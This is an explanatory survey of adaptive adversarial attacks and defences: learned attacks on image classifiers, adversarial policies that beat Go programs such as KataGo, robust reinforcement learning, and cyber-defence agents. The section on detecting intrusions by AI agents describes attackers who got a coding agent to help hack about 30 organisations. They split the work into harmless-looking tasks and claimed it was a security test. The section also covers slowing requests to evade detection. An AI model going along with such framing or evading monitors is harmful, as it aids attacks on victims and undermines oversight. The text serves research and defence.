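The fixed-radius defence shows how misleading a static evaluation can be. It stopped nearly every attack that used standard settings but almost none that could learn. Without a defence, BAGS succeeded in only 5% of cases before the learning program tuned it and in all of them afterwards, so a tester who tried only the standard version would have thought the undefended classifier quite safe from BAGS.

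The side that learned last usually did better, as in the small game with two defences and two attacks. Learning attacks beat the fixed radius, and a learning defence stopped the standard attacks. When that defence was frozen and BAGS was trained against it, BAGS succeeded in 30% of cases. The defence then adapted and reduced the attack's success to zero. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that the swings became smaller over successive rounds, which they take as a sign of an equilibrium. But when both sides learned at once, HSJA's success rate ranged from 1% to 23%, depending on the training settings. Such training is not guaranteed to converge, so these figures describe the best strategies the programs found, and better ones may exist.

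The defence's success also depended on which attacks it had been trained against. The OARS version of HSJA, which was not used in the original training, succeeded in 50% of cases, the same as against Blacklight. Retraining the defence against OARS reduced this to 5%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to OARS, because the test did not return explicit rejections and OARS had to treat every unsuccessful answer as one. With only 100 test cases, a rate near 50% could also be off by about 10 points either way.

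The defence reduced accuracy on ordinary queries by no more than about 0.3 points, from 91.7%. Adversarial training reduced it by about 4 points, and HSJA still succeeded every time. However, adversarial training did make the attack less effective. After 5,000 queries, the attack's average distance from the original picture was 0.75 with adversarial training and 0.41 without it. The limit of 3 was also generous, since an attacker who changes every colour value by the usual 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by a total distance of only about 1.7. Tsingenopoulos's team recommends using both defences together, because watching queries does nothing against an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model.

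Attacks would make up a far smaller share of queries in a real service than they did in the experiment. If the loss of 0.3 points stayed the same, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would give about 3,000 more wrong answers a day, and there might be no attacks to stop. The loss might be smaller when no attack is under way, but it could also be larger for users who send similar images for honest reasons, such as successive frames of a video. The ordinary queries in the experiment were separate pictures with added noise, which are much easier than video frames to tell apart from an attack. The experiment also allowed only one attack at a time.

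The learning programs adjusted only the controls that the researchers had given them. *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, a shorter paper by the same team, distinguishes inventing a new method of evading a defence from finding the best settings for that method, and says that only people had so far done the inventing. The agents in *Claudini* have since devised new attack algorithms against language models, which weakens that claim. A defence that has learned to counter one set of controls may fail once somebody adds another.

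### Detecting intrusions by AI agents

AI agents that break into networks may be easier to notice than human intruders because they work so fast and, as Google observed, often generate a lot of traffic. The companies that run the models can also monitor attackers' queries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported detecting a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. At the peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate that human operators could not have matched.

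The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping with a legitimate security test. This resembles a mimicry attack, because each request looked like ordinary work for a security company. Anthropic still found the campaign, which is encouraging for defenders who look at whole patterns of activity. But the detection rate cannot be calculated from one detected case, because nobody knows how many campaigns the company missed. Anthropic also did not say how many innocent customers its methods flagged.

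Attackers can slow down to look more normal. An agent that makes two requests a second sends 7,200 in an hour, but at one request a minute it would need five days to send as many. That may be too slow for a criminal who wants to attack thousands of websites before their owners install a patch. A spy who has found a zero-day can wait, since the attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied went unnoticed for months.

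Attackers can also train against the detector, as Avery did with his small malware-writing model. Speed may become a weaker sign of an attack because companies now use AI agents for ordinary work too. A detector that keeps learning from such a company's traffic will eventually classify rapid activity as normal, even if no attacker poisons its data.

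## Adversarial policies against Go programs

Attackers have far fewer options in the board game Go than against image classifiers and network monitors, which have to handle an enormous variety of inputs. Players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, so on each turn an attacker can only pass or choose one of at most 361 points. The best programs have played far above human level for years. Go is also a zero-sum game, so a program gets better by becoming harder to beat. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore see no fundamental conflict between ordinary strength and robustness, whereas adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures.

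Researchers have nevertheless beaten these programs with adversarial policies, which are agents that learn to make one particular opponent fail without learning to play well in general.

### How KataGo chooses a move

The attacks target KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then follows promising moves and replies until it reaches a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches. Tseng's team estimates that a version from December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to play better than the best human on record.

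KataGo learns by self-play. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and real self-play covers only a tiny fraction of them, mostly those that two copies of the same program tend to reach.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a method they call victim-play. They froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained an adversary with about 2% as many parameters to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from the victim's moves would have taught it ordinary Go. When it searched, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to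 a stronger version, and later gave the victim more search visits per move. In this threat model, the attacker can query the victim's network on any position but can't see its parameters or calculate gradients.

The first adversary won by exploiting a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules for computer Go, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. KataGo passed without first removing a few of the adversary's hopeless stones from its territory. The adversary then passed too and won on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang's team added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When the team repeated the training against this protected version, the new adversary used a completely different attack.

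### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary starts by placing a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo's stones join into a closed ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside.

KataGo could save its ring of stones by capturing the adversary's few stones inside it, which have little room and no way to escape. But its network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty points and captures the whole ring. Researchers call this a cyclic attack. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture.

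The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo, so its wins come from exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than from greater skill at Go.

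People can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A person who understood the attack could adapt it to a new opponent much better than Wang's adversary, which had discovered it but kept predicting KataGo's replies and won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

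### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks no longer lost to the original adversary.

Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary for about 1,155 more GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). It won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued this training against later networks. They report that fine-tuning raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much compute as was used to train the defended network. They do not say how many visits KataGo had in those games. At 4,096 visits, their adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023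 network.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training. The same adversary then won 3% of games against the May 2024 network. But another 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning, starting from Wang's second adversary, produced an attack that used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games. As with retrained spam filters, Wu's training worked against each attack it included but not against the next one.

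Tseng's team also found a "gift attack", which involves no ring. Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then has to capture one back, but that rule forbids the recapture. A group that the adversary had apparently lost then survives. One of the network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids, so missing information can't explain the mistake. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000. After Wu added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, it won none of 200 games. Tseng's team does not report retraining the attack afterwards, so this part of the defence has been tested only against a fixed attack.

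### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng's team next ran the arms race themselves, which they call iterated adversarial training. Each round had two steps:

1. Train KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stops rising. These games make up 18% of the total and self-play the rest, to preserve KataGo's ordinary strength.
2. Freeze the new KataGo and train the adversary to beat it.

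After each defence step, KataGo won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just faced. The network from the ninth and final round also beat every earlier adversary. But the ninth adversary, trained against that network, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

They also trained new adversaries that had never played against the intermediate networks. One started from an early version of Wang's adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It still learned its own form of the attack, with a ring surrounded by many stones that KataGo could have captured in a single move, and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

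### A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, as do the other vulnerable programs whose designs are public. These networks process each point together with its neighbours, so information from the far side of a large group arrives only after many layers. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer, so it might avoid the problem.

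Tseng's team trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. Using 65,536 visits, the transformer won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

The researchers also built a position on a small 11×11 board in which Black was winning and White had a ring. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. The closed ring therefore caused the error, even on a board where information has little distance to travel. At 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly.

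The table shows the adversaries' win rates for different amounts of search by the defended program. The last column compares the total compute used to train the adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, with the total used to train its victim.

| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
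| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from early version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from original adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
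| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The percentages in the last column make most of the attacks look less compute-intensive than they would in a comparison with the defence alone. The total for the nine-round network includes about 21,700 GPU-days from KataGo's earlier training. The nine defence steps and the eight attack steps before the last one added about 4,400. The new adversary that won 81% at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the total but about a third of the added compute. The transformer's 467% makes the attack look more compute-intensive than it was, because the researchers trained the transformer for a relatively short time. Fine-tuning the adversary took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

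### Three measures of robustness

Researchers can limit how far each pixel in an image may change. Go has no equivalent limit, so Tseng and colleagues propose three measures instead.

Human robustness compares a program's worst games with ordinary human play. A program is not human-robust if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a person of normal skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. All the defended programs fail this test, since an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring or decline to give the gift.

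Training-compute robustness is the cost of training a successful adversary. For a program π and a level *p*, it is

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \big\{\text{compute needed to train } \pi_{\text{adv}} \;:\; \Pr(\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1 - p \big\}$$

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than π. At *p* = 50% this can never exceed the cost of training π itself, because a copy of π would win half the games. With white-box access it is zero, since the attacker can simply copy the program. Experiments give only an upper bound, because somebody may find a cheaper attack.

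Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a Go program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. Tseng's team compares this rate with the rate in ordinary play, measured against a copy of the program that has a fixed amount of search. Extra search helped every defended program less against the strongest adversaries than in ordinary play.

### What the defences gained

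The nine rounds made some attacks much less effective. Giving the defended KataGo eight times as much search reduced the new adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, whereas Wang's original adversary still won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo at 10 million visits. Extra training didn't help the new adversary much at 4,096 visits. A second new adversary, trained further from Wang's finished one, also stopped improving.

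However, a program may still be vulnerable when an attacker stops making progress. Wang's original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. The ninth adversary had trained only against victims with up to 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The final network therefore still had weaknesses at high search, though they were harder to find. An attack's result also depended heavily on where its training started, so a tester who runs only one attack may easily miss the weakness.

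Pelrine's attempts show that the attacks also differ in difficulty for people. Against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to carry out the cyclic attack that had won 65% of games. The version with the larger ring worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits. Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo made a single visit per move, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. The cyclic attack on the transformer was the easiest, even at 65,536 visits.

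The gains came with a modest loss of strength in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the network from the ninth round. That network is still far above human level, and the loss may come from how the researchers mixed the training games rather than from an unavoidable trade-off between strength and robustness.

Learning to resist a known attack took much less compute than learning a new attack. The nine defence steps took 282 GPU-days in total, and the nine attack steps took 5,114, or 18 times as many. If both sides had equal hardware and took turns, with each step using the average compute for its side, the attacker would have a working attack only about 5% of the time, or 282/(5,114 + 282) by the formula used earlier for spam filters. This assumes that the defender obtains each attack as soon as it works and replaces every copy of the program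 after each defence step. Someone who downloads a network and never updates it remains vulnerable to the next attack indefinitely.

### Why nine rounds did not generalise

One explanation is that the attacks in training were too similar. Each adversary started from the previous one, and nothing in its training pushed it towards another method once its current one worked. The researchers also ran short of compute. From the fifth round to the eighth, the adversaries trained only against victims with 64 visits or fewer, and those from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against their victims even at 16 visits. The nine rounds therefore included fewer than nine strong attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program, and suggest developing ways to produce attacks with less compute.

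Another explanation is that the network never learned the concept that lets people stop all of these attacks easily. The adversaries from the nine rounds built rings of different sizes in different places, with different stones inside. A person who knows how to beat one would almost certainly beat them all. KataGo had to learn the variations largely one by one, and even then it occasionally lost to an adversary that plays very badly.

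The evidence doesn't show clearly which of these explanations is right. Over the first four rounds, the networks got steadily better at resisting the adversary that Tseng's team had trained against the December 2023 KataGo, although they had never played it. That adversary won only 5% of games against the final network. The training therefore taught the network something about rings in general, but the improvement stopped after the fourth round. The later adversaries were mostly weak, so the network may have needed more variety, or it may have reached the limit of what it could learn from examples of this kind. Training on a much more varied set of attacks and then testing with a new adversary would help show which is the case.

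A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' online summary of this work, suggested that some attacks work by delaying KataGo's loss until it is too many moves away for the program to detect. Wu replied that these attacks were still cyclic. Both may be right. Pelrine found that the decisive mistake can come many moves before KataGo loses the ring, which makes it harder for the search to correct the network. But if this delay were the only problem, the transformer's evaluation would not have changed so drastically when the researchers altered one stone.

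Tseng's team suspects that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only against copies of itself rarely explores positions that neither copy would create. Training against a population of opponents might help. Later results make it less likely that self-play is the only cause.

### Later networks and defences

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They took openings from 24 of Wang's published games, each with a ring already on the board, and played every opening 30 times against the original adversary. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 23.9% against the network with both layer types.

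The mixed network also predicted more accurately which stones would survive, so it seems to model these positions better. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. KataGo's networks had reduced the same adversary's wins to almost nothing before fine-tuned versions of that adversary beat them, so the 23.9% figure is weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against an adaptive attack.

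Their convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and still lost most of its games. This suggests that the weakness can arise without self-play, although the network was also much weaker than KataGo and may have lost some of those games through ordinary mistakes.

In April 2025, KataGo's website still described large groups and capturing races as a general weakness of Go networks. Its *Extra Networks* page adds that the problem is worse in very shallow networks, which have too few layers to process the whole board. In 2026, KataGo released new transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights, but it gives no results against cyclic attacks. The earlier transformer's failure is a reason for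 caution, since that network also played at a professional level and became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it got stronger.

The rule against passing too early has held up better than the trained defences because it makes the losing move impossible in every position it covers. However, one of the new adversaries against the nine-round network exploits a related KataGo setting that discourages early passing. This adversary starts the game by passing several times. When the adversary plays Black, KataGo could win at once by passing too, because White receives extra points for moving second, but the setting prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works as Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that the adversary would then have learned another cyclic attack.

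The cyclic and gift attacks also never won on boards smaller than 11×11. Wu considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved, meaning that KataGo has found most of the best opening lines, though without a rigorous proof. A program that plays almost perfectly leaves an adversary few mistakes to exploit, but nobody is close to playing perfectly on the full board.

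## Reinforcement learning agents for control and network defence

KataGo learned Go by reinforcement learning. Engineers use the same method to train controllers for robots and wind turbines, and researchers are using it to develop programs that defend computer networks. The learning program is the agent, and what it acts on, such as a robot or a network, is its environment. At each step the agent observes the environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which it learns to increase. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. This is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

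An attacker has more options here than in Go. Someone who wants a robot to fall over can push it, falsify its sensor readings or alter the commands that reach its motors.

### Disturbances within a budget

Robust reinforcement learning treats the problem as a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary. If the adversary falsifies the agent's observations, the agent needs the policy π that solves

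$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{with } a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t), \;\; \tilde{s}_t = \nu(s_t), \;\; \|\tilde{s}_t - s_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

*s*ₜ is the true state at step *t*, and *s̃*ₜ is the false version that the adversary ν substitutes for it. The sum of the rewards *r* is called the return. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The last condition is the adversary's budget, which keeps every false reading within ε of the true one. This is the defender's min-max problem again, except that the defender maximises its return instead of minimising the attack success rate.

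The physical meaning of the budget depends on what the adversary can disturb. A limit on forces might represent the strength of wind gusts, or the extra weight of a robot compared with its simulated version. A limit on changes to observations might represent the error from badly calibrated sensors. For actions, the budget limits the difference between the command the policy chose and the one the machine carries out. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists control errors, outside disturbances, simulation mistakes and deliberate attacks among the causes of such differences.

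A controller's mistakes can add up, unlike those of an image classifier, which makes one decision at a time. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. An agent that has only learned to steer steadily when its view is blurred may still choose the narrow bridge. To choose well, it has to consider the consequences of later errors.

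### From pushes to learned adversaries

In 2017 Pinto and colleagues trained an agent together with an adversary that applied disturbing forces to it. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, the resulting policies were robust in experiments but had no theoretical guarantee. In the same year other researchers showed that the fast gradient sign method, developed for images, could also make agents fail by slightly changing their observations.

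Zhang and colleagues responded in 2020 with a formal model of observation attacks. They proved that the loss in performance is limited if the policy chooses nearly the same actions for all observations within the attacker's budget, and they trained agents to behave this way. But they had no practical way to build an adversary that planned ahead, and Nakanishi and colleagues report that the resulting agents were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

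In 2021 Zhang's team found a way to train that stronger adversary. If the agent's policy is frozen, the adversary can treat the agent as part of its environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning, with the agent's losses as its reward. It can then accept a small effect now to cause a fall later. The team's method, ATLA, alternates between training the adversary and training the agent, which roughly doubles the computation needed. A later version, PA-ATLA, made the search easier by first choosing a harmful action and then calculating the false observation most likely to produce it.

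Gleave and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker may not need to disturb anything directly. They trained adversarial policies in simulated sports between two human-like figures, where the adversary controlled only its own body. In one game, where a runner had to get past a blocker, the adversarial blocker learned to collapse on the ground in odd positions, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The runner did better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, so the unfamiliar observations were causing its falls. Retraining the runner protected it against that adversary, but repeating the attack produced another that could beat it, as later happened in Go.

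### A current method and 2,328 attackers

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) introduces a method called Advis that needs no second agent. It works as follows:

1. Calculate limits on how far any false observation within the budget could change the policy's output.
2. Assume the worst within those limits, so that good actions become as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible.
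3. Use this assumption to reweight episodes already recorded in ordinary training. If an action had a probability of 50% and would have 25% under attack, the episode counts half as much. Two such actions reduce its weight to a quarter.
4. Use the reweighted episodes to estimate the return under attack, and adjust the policy to improve that return or bring it closer to the ordinary one.

With batches of similar size, Advis took about 1.4 times as long to train as an unprotected agent, while PA-ATLA took almost four times as long.

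Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200. They produced the attackers using three methods with many settings. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence were often ineffective against another, so a tester who reuses a few settings may overestimate an agent's robustness.

The table shows results for three simulated robots that have to move forward. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging attack. The budget ε was 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

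| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar actions within the budget (Zhang, 2020) | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Learned adversary (ATLA, 2021) | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis has the best worst case on all three robots, but on Hopper its ordinary return is 27% lower than that of Zhang's 2020 method. On HalfCheetah, Advis's lead over an older method, Radial, which has a worst case of 4,028, is small compared with the variation between episodes. Results also depend heavily on the attack used. On Walker2d, two of the three attack methods left PA-ATLA with a return of at least 3,736, but the third reduced it to 1,624.

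ATLA did worse than Zhang's earlier method on every robot, which is surprising because the learned adversary was supposed to correct that method's weakness. The comparison may be unfair to ATLA. Earlier researchers had combined the two methods, but Andam and colleagues tested each one alone and gave all of them the same 2 million training steps. They also chose each method's settings partly by its results against the same attacks, so all the worst-case figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

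### Three ways to train both sides

Researchers who train an attacker and a defender together must choose which opponents each side faces. The simplest scheme is to alternate best responses, with each side training in turn against a frozen copy of the other's latest version, as in the nine rounds with KataGo.

In simultaneous self-play, neither side is frozen:

1. Let the current attacker and defender play a batch of episodes.
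2. Update both policies from the results.
3. Repeat with the updated policies.

Training the attacker and defender at the same time avoids long separate training runs, but each side learns against an opponent that keeps changing. If one side becomes much stronger, the other may lose every time and learn little about which of its actions were better.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep the old policies and add to them. *CyGym* (2025), a framework for simulating network attacks and defences, describes the procedure:

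1. Start with a few policies for each side.
2. Play every attacker against every defender and record the average results in a table.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of that table, which gives each side a mixture of its existing policies.
4. For each side, train a new policy to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies and return to step 2, stopping when they no longer gain anything.

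Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the defender starts with rock and the players then take turns choosing the best response to the other's last choice. The attacker chooses paper, the defender scissors, the attacker rock, the defender paper, the attacker scissors and the defender rock again. After these six choices the cycle repeats, as play also does in the game with two defences and two attacks.

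Simultaneous self-play can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if the defender plays rock slightly too often, the attacker shifts towards paper, the defender then shifts towards scissors, and so on. The probabilities circle around one third each without settling there.

PSRO reaches the equilibrium in three rounds if both sides start with rock:

| Round | Available policies | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its average gain |
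|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any | 0 |

The mixture is as exploitable in the second round as in the first, so the population can make progress even when its exploitability does not fall. The mixture settles in the third round because rock is still available when scissors is added.

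Fictitious play, an older method, trains each new policy against the average of the opponent's past policies. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, give the update as

$$\pi_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{BR}}$$

where π_k is the average so far and π_BR is the best response to the opponent's average. In rock-paper-scissors, the best responses keep changing, but the averages approach one third each.

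In robot control and network defence, reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response, so a PSRO population that has stopped improving may not be at an equilibrium. Karthikeyan and Pant also note that a limited training budget can fill the population with poorly trained policies.

### False sensor readings on a wind farm

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) compared training schemes on a simulated wind farm with two turbines. The front turbine slows the wind that reaches the one behind it. A controller can turn the front turbine slightly away from the wind to steer its wake aside, which reduces that turbine's output but can increase the total. The team measured the total against the output of two turbines that always face the wind.

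The adversary could falsify the wind speed by up to 4 metres per second, the wind direction by 10 degrees, the turbine's angle to the wind by 20 degrees and the power reading by half a megawatt. It could change each error by only a tenth of its limit every ten seconds, so it needed 100 seconds to reach the full amount. The team trained one controller with random errors for comparison, and others under three schemes:

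- The arms race alternated best responses, and each side trained only against the other's latest version.
- Self-play trained both sides at once.
- In what the team called synthetic self-play, each controller trained against all earlier adversaries, chosen with equal probability. This resembles PSRO but does not calculate an equilibrium mixture.

Self-play settled into a state where the adversary dominated the controller. This alone does not show that the adversary was good, because one side's score can rise when the other side is weak, as Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*. The adversary did also do the most harm to a conventional controller that was not part of the training. But when Quick and colleagues played the best agents from each scheme against one another, the most robust controller and the most damaging adversary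 both came from the arms race.

The best arms-race controller still produced 7.9% more power than the baseline in its worst match. The controller trained with random errors lost 39% in its worst match. In one attack on it, the adversary made the rear turbine's power reading drop to zero, and the controller ordered angles that would probably have broken a real turbine.

The 7.9% is the worst result against a few selected adversaries, so it may not be the lowest possible. The arms-race adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, and a new adversary trained against the winning controller would probably lower the figure. The controllers also lost abilities they had learned earlier. The one from round 6 could no longer cope with random errors, and the one from round 9 did badly when the sensors were accurate. Quick and colleagues think that probably none of the schemes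 would ever converge.

According to the paper, different random seeds would almost certainly give different results, so the ranking of the schemes is uncertain. Self-play ran in a single simulation while the other schemes used six in parallel, which may have affected the comparison. The wind was always between 6 and 7 metres per second, came from nearly the same direction and had no added turbulence.

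The conventional controller calculates the turbine's angle from a model of the wake. False readings could remove its advantage over the baseline, but could not make it perform worse than the baseline, because the turbines always measured their angles from the true wind direction. The study assumed this protection and argued that real turbines usually have safety limits against extreme angles. Such limits might have prevented much of the 39% loss without adversarial training, but they would not have recovered the 7.9% gain.

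### Competing programs in Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself elsewhere in memory or search for enemies before attacking. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve warriors over many rounds.

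In each round, the model repeatedly altered existing warriors, and the system kept the best warrior for each type of behaviour, judged by how long it survived and how many opponents it eliminated. Types were defined by how much memory a warrior used and how many processes it started. Keeping the best of each type prevented one early success from taking over the search. The winner joined the opponents for the next round, so each new warrior fought in the same memory as the earlier winners. Unlike PSRO, the method did not calculate an equilibrium mixture.

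The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3% of those programs, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But each evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them on average, so most were specialised to beat one opponent.

They then ran many rounds from 96 different starting programs. Later warriors did better against 317 human-written programs not seen in training, even when each warrior trained only against the previous winner. Alternating best responses can therefore produce general improvement as well as cycles. Training against up to ten previous winners reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among three warriors by 77%.

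The warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against different opponents, although their code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak and appeared only in the combined results of many runs. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Kumar and colleagues suggest using similar methods to test real systems before release. The experiment supports training against a history of opponents, but the human-written programs used for testing did not adapt to the evolved warriors. Core War also has no users whose work a defender must protect, so nothing penalises a warrior for destroying everything else in memory.

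### Agents that defend simulated networks

An agent defending a network can isolate a computer, stop a suspicious process or restore a machine from a clean copy, but it has to consider that each action may interrupt somebody's work, even if the machine was never compromised. Most research on training such agents uses simulators, because nobody can train an agent on real intrusions into a working network. CybORG is one of these simulators, and the CAGE challenges are competitions built on it.

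In CAGE Challenge 2, one agent defended a network against one attacker. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) compared the entries and found that hierarchical agents, which divide decisions between higher and lower levels, did best. It also found that the defenders' strategies depended on the attacker's. An agent trained against one attacker may therefore do badly against another.

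Challenge 4 uses a team of defenders and a scripted attacker that chooses its next step at random, with probabilities that depend on how far it has got on a machine. The defenders lose points when users cannot work or reach services and when the attacker completes a disruptive action, so scores are negative and those closer to zero are better.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested the challenge's two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against a second, hand-written attacker. It has the same types of action as the original but chooses them with different probabilities. For example, after scanning a machine, the new attacker tries to break in 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the original. It also returns more often to machines it already controls and spends more time disrupting services. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and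 H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, both about six times the original loss.

*Trident* (2026) used a trained attacker instead. Its 7-billion-parameter language model learned to plan attacks and discovered by itself how to avoid decoys. The attacker reportedly reduced the defenders' performance in Challenge 4 by 628% on average, which would mean their loss rose to about seven times its original size if the percentage is relative to that loss. In another simulator, CyberWheel, it removed over 99% of the defenders' reward. The hand-written attacker had done almost as much damage in Challenge 4 without any learning, although the two studies may not be directly comparable.

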